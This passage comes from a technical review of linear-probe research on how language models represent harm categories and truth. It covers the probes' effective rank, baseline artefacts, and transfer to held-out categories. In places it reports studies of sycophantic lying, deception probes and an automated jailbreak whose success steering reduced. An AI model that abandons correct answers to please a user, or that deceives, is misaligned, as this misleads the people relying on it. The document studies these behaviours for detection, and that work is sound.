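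At every layer except the second-to-last, a single axis held at least 95 per cent of the sum of squared singular values of the 55 weight vectors, so their effective rank at that threshold was 1. The pattern in Qwen2 7B was similar but weaker, and the effective rank fell to 1 only at lower thresholds.

To see how strong this result is, suppose all 55 directions have length one and every pair has the same cosine r. The largest axis then lies along their average, and its share of the total is

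(1 + 54r) / 55

The other 54 axes divide the rest equally.

| Cosine between every pair | Share held by the largest axis | Axes needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 53 |
| 0.6 | 61% | 49 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 28 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 1 |

In Qwen2, the hate direction had an average cosine of 0.6 with the other categories. If that were typical of all the subcategories, it would take 49 axes to reach 95 per cent of the total. Reaching it with one axis requires cosines of about 0.95, or angles of only 18 degrees. The count is unstable near this threshold. In the table, raising the cosine from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the number of axes from 28 to 1.

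If hate were an exception, that could explain part of the disagreement between the two results, but probably not all of it, because Zhao and colleagues found differences between other categories too. If 50 subcategories had exactly the same direction and the five hate subcategories shared another, at a cosine of 0.6 to the first, the largest axis would still hold 94 per cent of the total. The overall rank can therefore be low even when one category differs a lot from the rest, and that category could be the one missing from a set of weak labels.

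Unequal vector lengths are another possible explanation, because the decomposition used the raw probe weights, which give longer vectors more influence. This is unlikely to matter much. For one vector to account for 95 per cent of the total alongside 54 perpendicular vectors of equal length, it would have to be 32 times as long as each of them, and the researchers trained all the probes with the same settings.

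### What the dominant direction might represent

Other dimensions can contain information about harm even when the probes have a low rank. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from 90 to 87 per cent. The new directions also resembled each other, though less closely than the original ones. At every layer, their effective rank was above 1 with the 95 per cent threshold and 1 with an 84 per cent threshold.

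Counting the second set of probes as a second kind of harm would also be wrong. In the toy case with formal and informal prompts, the probe's direction was (1, −1). Ablating it moves the harmful prompts to (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5), and leaves the harmless ones at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). A new direction along (1, 1) still ranks the harmful prompt higher in six of the nine pairs. The groups differed in only one way, but the first probe's direction didn't match that difference exactly, so some of it survived the ablation.

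The probes' weight vectors also did not group by CatQA's harm categories. The researchers clustered the vectors and compared the clusters with the categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072. The more likely explanation is that the small differences that remained between the probes were mostly noise. It is also possible that the model barely distinguishes CatQA's categories, but Zhao and colleagues' results are evidence against that.

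The probes' highest-scoring words suggest that the dominant direction isn't purely about harm either. The researchers ran the probes over 300 passages from a toxicity dataset. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Other high scores reflected a word's usual associations rather than its context. For example, "weapon" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives, and "threat" scored 0.85 in a forecast of thunderstorms.

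Shah and colleagues offer an ablation experiment as further support for a low rank, but its two interventions barely changed how often Llama replied safely, so their results would be similar whatever the rank. On 100 harmful prompts, Llama's replies were safe 89 per cent of the time without any change, and 91 per cent of the time with either the dominant direction or all 55 directions ablated. The two interventions differed more on a general knowledge test, where the model scored 60 per cent without the dominant direction and 51 per cent without all 55.

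Steering gave clearer results. Pushing Llama's activations away from the dominant direction nearly eliminated unsafe replies to the same prompts and cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak method from 94 to 50 per cent. In Qwen2, the jailbreak success rate stayed at 100 per cent. The direction therefore affects behaviour in at least one model, but we can't infer from this how many other directions do.

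### Sharing one set of harmless prompts

Every subcategory uses the same ten Alpaca prompts as its baseline, which makes the directions look more alike than they are. Shared benign prompts may have had the same effect on Joad and colleagues' refusal directions. An example with invented numbers shows the effect for difference-in-means. Suppose fraud and hate have the same true harm direction, and the true difference between harmful and harmless averages has a squared length of 1. Each average comes from a small sample, so it differs from its true value by a random error with a squared length of 0.5.

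Random errors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, so their squared lengths add. Each estimated direction has a squared length of about 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, where the 1 comes from the true difference and each 0.5 from the error in one set of prompts. If each category has its own harmless prompts, the two estimates share only the true difference, and their cosine is about 1/2 = 0.5. If the categories use the same harmless prompts, the estimates also share that set's error, and their cosine is about 1.5/2 = 0.75.

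The next table adds a case in which the two true directions are perpendicular and a case with ten times as many prompts, which reduces the squared error to 0.05.

| True directions | Squared error of each average | Cosine with separate harmless sets | Cosine with a shared harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| identical | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| perpendicular | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
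| perpendicular | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Small samples add error that makes identical directions look different. When directions are measured from a shared baseline, error in that baseline also makes unrelated directions look similar, but not nearly parallel. As the error grows, the cosine between them approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it, because the errors in the harmful averages remain independent. Sampling error alone therefore can't explain an axis that holds 95 per cent of the total.

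A consistent difference between the datasets could raise the cosines between harm directions. CatQA consists of questions, whereas Alpaca contains everyday instructions of many kinds, so the two differ in form as well as harm. This difference affects all 55 comparisons, and adding more prompts won't reduce it. If the true harm directions had cosines of 0.6 and squared lengths of 1, a shared style difference with a squared length of 7 would raise the cosines to (0.6 + 7)/(1 + 7) = 0.95. The style difference would have to be about 2.6 times as long as the harm difference, which is large but not absurd for two datasets written for different purposes. These numbers apply to difference-in-means, and trained probes may weight style differently.

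Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, using the same ordinary questions as a baseline for both. To check whether the shared baseline distorted the comparison, they trained a classifier directly on the two kinds of request, leaving out the ordinary questions. It separated them perfectly in cross-validation, with average scores of +81 and −78, while the ordinary questions scored about +3. The researchers concluded that this ruled out an artefact of the shared baseline. The test shows that the two kinds of request differ even without the baseline, but not how much of the cosine of 0.25 between their directions comes from sharing it.

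### Subtracting the average first

Shah and colleagues decomposed the raw probe weights and describe no step that subtracts the average probe first. Without that step, called *centring*, the largest axis mostly reflects what the probes have in common. Centring removes this common part, so the axes describe how the probes differ.

Centring the directions before counting can change the result completely. If 55 directions all have cosines of 0.95 with each other, their uncentred effective rank is 1 at the 95 per cent threshold. After centring, it is 52, and it would also be 52 if the cosines were 0.6. The uncentred count therefore reflects how much the categories share, while centring gives the number of ways they differ, however small those differences are, so many of the 52 axes could be noise.

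Centring also solves the baseline problem for difference-in-means. Each category's vector is its harmful average minus the same harmless average, so subtracting the mean of all the vectors cancels the harmless average exactly. But it also cancels any real harm signal shared by all the categories, and that signal matters most for learning from incomplete labels. Measuring it requires a better choice of harmless prompts.

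The number of dimensions also depends on which features researchers use to count them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) shows this for safe prompts, though not for harm itself. It measures how many axes account for 90 per cent of the variance among safe prompts, using features from a sparse autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B the count was 72 with all the features, 51 with a selected subset, and 22 with a subset chosen separately for each cluster of similar prompts. Part of the last drop is expected, because prompts within a cluster vary less.

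### Small samples, fitting methods and tokens

Twenty prompts leave a probe's direction largely undetermined. Khindkar and Povarova fitted their probes on ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and they note that any linear classifier can separate so few examples perfectly. Twenty activations span at most 20 dimensions, so we could change the weights along more than 3,500 others without changing any prediction on the training data. Shah and colleagues trained on every token, which adds examples, but tokens from the same prompt are far from independent.

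The weights along those undetermined dimensions depend on how training starts and proceeds. Plain gradient descent on a linear probe changes the weights only along combinations of the training activations and leaves the other components at their starting values. These unchanged components will make the probes look less alike if each starts from different random weights, and more alike if they all start from the same weights. The effective rank could then partly reflect how researchers initialized the probes.

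Different fitting methods can also find very different directions in the same activations. Llorente-Saguer compared several methods across 12 models. Directions from linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts for the spread within each class, were on average 9 degrees from one other method's directions and 73 degrees from another's. Random directions were 88 degrees away. An angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.29, so changing the method can make more difference than the gap between hate and other harms in Qwen2. Cosines between Shah and colleagues' trained probes therefore aren't directly comparable with those between Zhao and colleagues' differences in means.

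The choice of tokens probably pushes the probes further towards a common direction. In "How do I make a phishing page?", the activations at "How do I" contain nothing about phishing, but the training data still labels them harmful. The easiest way for a probe to classify those tokens is to learn how questions in the harmful dataset tend to begin, and questions about fraud and hate begin in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by reading activations only at the last token of the instruction.

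### Vocabulary can separate the categories

Differences in subject have the opposite effect to differences in style. They can inflate the number of harm dimensions found when comparing CatQA categories with general instructions, as Zhao and colleagues did.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how early in a model information about a request's category appears. They trained linear probes for ten harm categories from the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, using Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the last token of the prompt. All 10,583 training prompts were harmful, so the probes could not succeed by separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, and there was no harmless baseline to distort the results. The table shows the results on 982 new prompts at block (layer) 22 of 28, which the researchers chose using separate validation data.

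| Harm category | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hate and identity hate | 0.972 |
| Privacy | 0.963 |
| Criminal planning and confessions | 0.961 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.949 |
| Sexual content | 0.943 |
| Profanity | 0.938 |
| Controlled substances | 0.937 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.918 |
| Violence | 0.904 |
| Harassment | 0.889 |

The average was 0.937, against 0.497 for probes trained on shuffled labels. But it was already 0.903 at the first block, which is more than nine-tenths of the total improvement over chance. The last token of a chat prompt is the same for every request, so after one block its activation can differ between requests only because of what a single attention step has gathered from earlier words. At that depth the probes probably rely on vocabulary. Topics unrelated to harm, such as gardening and cooking, would presumably be just as easy to separate.

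Ten separable categories therefore aren't evidence of ten dimensions of harm. The later blocks may still contain more than vocabulary. A later activation might represent a threat as a threat whatever its wording, and the AUROC on ordinary test prompts would hardly change. Topic probably lowers the cosines in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, while a shared baseline and shared style probably raise them in Shah and colleagues', so the true overlap between harms likely lies between the two results.

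### Controls for a sound count

The matched pairs that Park and colleagues wrote remove most of the difference in topic and give each category its own baseline of harmless prompts, so the errors are independent. Decomposing their 11 category vectors would be a simple test of the disagreement between the two studies. If the cosines between them were all 0.6, the largest axis would hold 64 per cent of the total. If it held 95 per cent, the low rank would be hard to attribute to style.

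We also need to know how reliably a study can estimate each direction. *Split-half stability* is the cosine between two estimates of the same category's direction from separate halves of the prompts. In the invented example, with separate harmless sets, fraud and hate had a cosine of 0.5 even though their true directions were identical. Two independent estimates of the fraud direction, from samples of the same size, would also have a cosine of 0.5. Dividing the cosine between categories by the typical cosine within them gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is correct. If the two halves use the same harmless prompts, the stability will appear to be 0.75 and the correction will be too small. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions passed a check of this kind, with cosines close to 1.

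Random directions are a poor baseline for the 95 per cent figure because they leave out the error that the probes share by being compared with the same harmless set. The largest axis of 55 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions holds only about 2 per cent of the total. If we instead drew 55 sets of ordinary prompts at random and compared each with the same harmless set of equal size, the shared error would give the difference-in-means vectors cosines of about 0.5. The largest axis would then hold 51 per cent, even though there was no true difference to find. A stricter baseline would also reproduce the style of the harmful prompts, by using harmless questions on CatQA's subjects in CatQA's form. If the largest axis still held nearly 95 per cent with those questions, most of what the 55 probes share would be something other than harm.

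Finally, a direction should work on data from other sources. Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes into one classifier, which classified a prompt as harmful if any probe did, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. Its average accuracy across layers was 65 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the individual probes on test examples from the original datasets, CatQA and Alpaca. The tests differ, but a drop this large suggests that much of what the probes had learned was specific to those datasets.

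Researchers can also use data from other sources to decide how many dimensions to keep. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) built a ten-dimensional harm subspace from directions computed separately in languages with plenty of training text. In Llama, the subspace classifier raised scores on two benchmarks it had not been trained on, from 0.653 to 0.765 and from 0.560 to 0.713. In Qwen and Gemma, a single direction did best. The same test would work for directions computed from categories of harm instead of languages. Researchers could add these directions one at a time and stop when another no longer improves accuracy on new prompts.

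## Whether truth has one direction where harm has many

Studies of truth directions have found both shared and separate parts, as with harm. Truth may seem more unified because "Paris is in France" and "seven is a prime number" are true in much the same sense, whereas fraud and hate speech are harmful for different reasons. If models represented truth as a single concept and harm as several, weak labels for truth in a few subjects might bring out truth in general, while weak labels for harm would bring out only the categories they cover.

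### The case for a single truth direction

The idea that truth has one direction comes largely from Marks and Tegmark, who found that a probe trained on one set of true and false statements often worked on statements about other topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether wording could explain this by comparing their probes with classifiers trained on the text alone. On two datasets that compare the sizes of numbers, the text classifiers reached 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe's success within those datasets is weak evidence of a truth direction. Transfer is better evidence, because when trained on the number datasets and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier was at chance, while the best probe reached 97 per cent.

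Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that truth probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this failure with two directions. One separates true from false in both kinds of statement, and the other separates them in plain statements but reverses them in negated ones.

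For example, suppose true plain statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), while true negated statements lie at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2). A probe trained on plain statements learns the direction (1, 2). It scores true negated statements at −3 and false ones at 3, so it ranks them backwards. Training on both kinds cancels the second number and leaves (1, 0), which separates true from false statements of both kinds.

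*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. The shares were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and by the middle layers the general direction was dominant. The model therefore seems to need both directions mainly in its earlier layers, after which one is nearly enough for simple facts.

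More capable models also handle negation more consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on its negated statements exceeded 0.5, a lenient threshold. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the 70B chat model. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to exam and trivia questions. Keeping only the trivia answers that a probe classed as true raised accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent.

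Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the broadest claim in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false statements. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 per cent in accuracy on others, but those trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred well.

### Five types of truth and two ways of lying

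In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically, mainly on five types of truth. They argue that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
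| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A description of an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" |

The researchers added two forms of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked the questions again with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so they counted true statements as lies.

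In Llama 3.3 70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain, and the probes for the five types of truth also worked well on each other's domains. A probe trained on definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both forms of lying. The probes for lying also did poorly on truth. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

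The choice of labels explains part of the expectation-inverted result. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank those statements backwards, with an AUROC of 0, while one that tracked honesty in context would score close to 1. The factual probes' score of 0.55 fits neither, so they probably track a mix of the two or something else.

Pressure from a user seems to change how the model represents a false answer, which would explain the sycophancy result. Labels don't explain it, because the results were much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that the sycophantic answers were also false. Difficulty probably isn't the main reason either, since the questions came from MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Bao and colleagues' probes worked.

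A probe trained on all the domains did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one domain doesn't always find it.

### How separate probes can miss a shared direction

To see how this can happen, suppose true and false statements differ by 1 unit along a direction that all domains share, and by 3 units along a direction specific to their own domain (these numbers are invented). Random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A difference-in-means probe trained on one domain points mostly along that domain's own direction, which doesn't help in other domains. Training on more domains averages out the specific directions, so the probe points more along the shared one.

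The table compares this case with one in which the domains share nothing and have only their own directions.

| Domains in the training data | Shared direction: AUROC on training domains | Shared direction: AUROC on a new domain | Nothing shared: AUROC on training domains | Nothing shared: AUROC on a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
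| 6 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

In the first case, transfer between two domains is barely better than chance, although the shared direction alone would score 0.76 in both. So a general direction can exist even when transfer between pairs of domains is poor. The improvement with 40 domains also resembles what Liu and colleagues found.

A probe trained jointly on two domains scores 0.93 even if the domains share nothing, because it can add their separate directions together. A joint probe's success on its training domains is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones. To tell a shared concept from a combination, we need to test the probe on a domain left out of training.

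In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B had answered a question correctly. Probes for similar tasks, such as two sets of general knowledge questions, worked on each other's datasets, but probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer to other tasks. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than that dataset's own probe, whichever dataset was left out. No weighted sum of the other six probes matched a dataset's own probe either.

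The researchers' conclusion that truth has a different, nearly perpendicular direction in each task goes further than the evidence. In the example, a shared direction exists, yet a probe trained on six domains scores 0.67 on a new one, far below the new domain's own probe. Only a fall to chance would suggest that the tasks share nothing. The researchers also described cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but in 3,584 dimensions a cosine of 0.4 is far above what random directions would give. And whether a model answered correctly isn't quite the same property as whether a statement is true, since it also depends on how hard the question was.

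Work on deception supports the idea that a shared part exists but is hard to find. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that probes restricted to a few principal axes of the activations performed almost as well on a new domain as probes trained on that domain. But the axes that best separated honest from deceptive text were not reliably the ones that transferred.

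### An angle weighted by the data

Ying and colleagues tested whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's domain. The plain cosine accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in AUROC (an R² of 0.56). Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 in a similar comparison, which is an R² of 0.35. Ying and colleagues replaced the plain cosine with the *Mahalanobis cosine*,

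cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where a and b are the two probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. If the activations varied equally in every direction, this would be the plain cosine.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. The numerator of the formula is the covariance between the two sets of scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

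Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and the two axes are uncorrelated. Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) are interchangeable in practice, because the second axis hardly affects either probe's scores. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995, although their plain cosine of −0.92 makes them look almost opposite.

Real activations have many axes like the second one. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, but the researchers estimated that their data effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. Training leaves a probe's weights along the other dimensions mostly random, which lowers the plain cosine without affecting predictions. With the Mahalanobis cosine, the R² rose to 0.98. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the R² was at least 0.957 with the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 with the plain cosine.

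The fit is near-perfect partly because a domain's own probe ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores must rank them well too. The calculation also requires a probe trained on the new domain, and therefore labels from it. We can use it to explain why transfer succeeded or failed, but not to predict whether labels for fraud will be enough for hate speech.

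### Directions that read well and directions that steer well

Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific truth directions. They first trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark about concealing insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these directions worked in their own domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

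Repeatedly removing directions can turn up leftovers of the same signal, as it could with Shah and colleagues' harm probes, so the five general directions may not be five distinct concepts. A second experiment gives better evidence that different types of truth share some directions. The researchers erased all linearly readable information about one type of truth, then trained new probes on the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly in its own domain, but transferred to only some of the other domains. In the best-fitting explanation, most of the information was in directions shared by three to six domains.

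Domain-specific directions worked better for steering than the general direction. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a plausible wrong one. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. On the questions the model was already most confident about, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively.

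These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only 1.05, and the paper describes no random direction for comparison. The test also favoured the specific directions because many of them came from factual datasets, whereas the general one included sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general direction. The best direction for detecting falsehoods across domains can therefore be a poor one for improving factual answers, but this result doesn't show that a general truth direction has no role in the model.

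Chat training also changes how much the truth types share. Probes trained on four of them (all except ethical truth) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The separation is less certain in Qwen models, where it appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

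*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harm probes trained on base models kept similar AUROCs in two kinds of successor model, although further training had rotated the harm direction by up to 35 degrees. Much of the original direction remained, since the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82. The study followed one general harm signal and did not test whether the directions for different harm categories moved apart during training, as those for sycophancy and factual truth did.

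### Harder statements and different instructions

A model can represent a statement as true only if it can tell that the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues gradually made this harder to determine. They started with single facts about cities, then asked whether a list contained exactly two cities in a given country. They also used sums with one, two or three operations.

In Llama 3.1 8B, truth probes were nearly perfect on single facts from the early or middle layers, but they worked on arithmetic and on counting over longer lists only from much later layers. Probes stopped transferring well as the tasks became harder. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Even probes trained on sums with three operations did poorly on such sums under some prompts.

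Some of these failures may come more from the model's limited abilities than from its truth directions. The labels recorded whether each statement was true, and the researchers did not check whether the model could work out the answers. If Llama can't compute a three-step sum, there may be no truth signal to find. The low transfer to lists of five is harder to explain this way, because the right probe could detect whether those statements were true.

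Putting the instruction "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the probe directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements, but it also improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without the instruction and 1.0 with it. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it. Asking for a judgement of correctness may lead the model to represent "correct" in the same way across tasks before it answers.

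This is a warning for studies of harm, most of which compare directions from bare requests. Asking a model whether each request could cause harm might make the categories look more alike, but part of that similarity would come from the instruction, as it does for truth.

### Truth and harm on the same measures

Search methods designed for refusal also find several directions for truth. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) adapted Wollschläger and colleagues' cone search to models answering "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. They looked for directions that turned "Yes" into "No" on true statements when removed, and "No" into "Yes" on false statements when added.

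| Model | Answers switched by ablation, one-dimensional cone | Answers switched by ablation, five-dimensional cone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 27.1% |

The figures for five dimensions are averages over random directions in each cone. As with refusal, the larger cones worked better in larger models. A five-dimensional cone probably reflects how many directions can influence a single yes-or-no decision rather than how many concepts are involved, since the searches found one for the truth of simple facts as well as for refusal. None of these searches looked for a cone of harm directions, so the comparison applies only to refusal.

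The next table sets truth beside harm on the other measures, using the closest available results.

| Measure | Truth | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | Azizian and colleagues: mostly below 0.5 between seven tasks in Qwen2.5 7B | Zhao and colleagues: 0.6 on average between hate and other categories in Qwen2 7B |
| Transfer | Ying and colleagues: AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth, about 0.55 from factual truth to sycophantic lying | Zhao and colleagues: the adult content direction changed 100% of judgements on hate requests, the political campaigning direction 32% |
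| Joint training | Ying and colleagues: one probe matched the best single-domain probes | No equivalent result from the same models and data |
| Steering with a specific direction and a pooled one | Ying and colleagues: +0.05 and −0.07 in log-probability difference | Zhao and colleagues: 100% and 52% of hate requests judged harmless |

Harm looks more unified than truth when measured by plain cosine, the opposite of the claimed contrast. But this comparison is weak evidence. Azizian and colleagues compared trained probes, whose plain cosines are probably too low because of dimensions that barely vary. Zhao and colleagues compared differences in means, which suffer less from this problem, and their categories came from a single list of similar questions. Weighting by covariance might also change the harm cosines.

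The steering results for truth and harm are more alike, since in both cases a direction from a relevant domain worked better than one pooled over many domains. But the pooled harm direction still clearly moved outputs the intended way, while the general truth direction slightly worsened the answers.

Trends with model size and capability don't consistently separate truth from harm either. Bao and colleagues found that truth becomes more consistent across negation in more capable models, while Zhao and colleagues found that harm categories are more distinct in newer ones. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for different kinds of deception became less interchangeable as models grew. The average performance gap between probes transferred from another domain and probes trained on the domain itself rose from 0.336 in a 12-billion-parameter model to 0.425 in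 a 27-billion-parameter one, even after choosing the best layer for the new domain.

How unified a concept looks also depends on how different the test domains are. In *Rift* (2026), probes for lies transferred perfectly between three subjects, but all the lies used the same template, which the paper warns the probes may have learned. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found that five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each cluster and poor transfer between them, so even a single named form of dishonesty can cover several distinct things. Their five deception datasets showed no such split.

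Researchers have measured both truth and harm in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, but the truth and harm studies used different layers, tokens and ways of fitting directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Shah and colleagues' harm probes used attention outputs, while the truth probes used the residual stream.

Two studies come closer to a fair comparison by probing both truth and harm with one method. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) covers truthfulness and toxicity in two small models, and *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) covers harmfulness and mathematical correctness in seven reasoning models. Both treat each concept as one target, so they can't show whether truth or harm is more fragmented. A fair test would use matched pairs for every type of truth and category of harm in one model, and leave out one domain at a time when training the probes.

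### A difference of degree

On this evidence, truth and harm differ only in degree, and it isn't certain which is more unified. Simple facts share a direction that transfers well across subjects but fails on some forms of lying. Harm has a general component and residuals specific to each category, some of which also make requests look harmful. Both fit the pattern that Ying and colleagues call a spectrum, which they suggest may also fit other concepts, including toxicity.

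Truth and harm differ more clearly in where their labels come from. Whether Paris is in France is a fact about the world, but people decide whether lobbying belongs on a list of harms. CatQA includes it, but another list could leave it out without making a factual error. Some truth labels also depend on people, since authors decide what is true in their fiction and people's moral views determine which ethical statements count as true. Bao and colleagues also caution that truth probes may partly track widely accepted beliefs, which models learn from human text.

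Probes trained on factual truth also worked on ethical statements such as "This is wrong", so a truth direction might also work on claims such as "this request could cause harm", however many directions the harms themselves occupy. But such a claim is only as definite as the meaning of "harm". A strong model may be able to detect that a supervisor has mislabelled a fact, because it has other evidence about the world. If a supervisor leaves tax advice off a list of harms, knowledge of tax isn't enough to determine whether that was a mistake.

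## How harm probes fare on categories they were not trained on

Harm categories share a general component, so a probe trained on fraud, malware and weapons should detect some hate speech too. Testing how much it detects measures the overlap more directly than cosine similarity does, and resembles the case where someone's training labels omit a category. Researchers have tested harm probes on unfamiliar prompts many times since 2025, but most tests changed the wording or source of the prompts rather than the category of harm.

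### Holding out a category

The most direct test is to train a probe on every harm category except one, such as hate. The researcher then picks a threshold at which the probe flags a fixed share of harmless prompts, say 5 per cent, and measures what share of hate requests score above it. Repeating this for each category gives a detection rate for each. Some categories are hard to detect even with labels, so the researcher also needs to train a probe with hate included, to see how much of a low detection rate comes from leaving hate out.

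Any probe can detect more harm by flagging more prompts, so the false-alarm rate has to be fixed. AUROC avoids that problem by averaging over all thresholds, but it can stay high while detection at a strict threshold falls sharply. Suppose a category's harmful and harmless prompts are 4 standard deviations apart along its own harm direction, and activations vary equally in every direction. A probe whose cosine with that direction is c separates the two groups by 4c standard deviations.

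| Cosine between the probe and the category's direction | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 77% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 33% | 13% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 1% |

In Qwen2, the hate direction had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for the other categories. At that cosine, the probe in this example misses nearly half of the hate requests at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, even though its AUROC looks excellent.

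### Two failures with the same detection rate

A probe can miss a new category because its direction doesn't separate harmful from harmless prompts there, or because it separates them at different scores than in the training categories. The detection rate alone doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose harmless prompts in the training categories score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5 per cent of the harmless prompts and 99 per cent of the harmful ones. The table shows two new categories in which the same threshold flags almost no harmful prompts.

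| Failure in the new category | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | AUROC | Detection at the old threshold | Detection with the threshold reset to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction never learned | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% |
| Threshold doesn't carry over | −4 | 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 99% |

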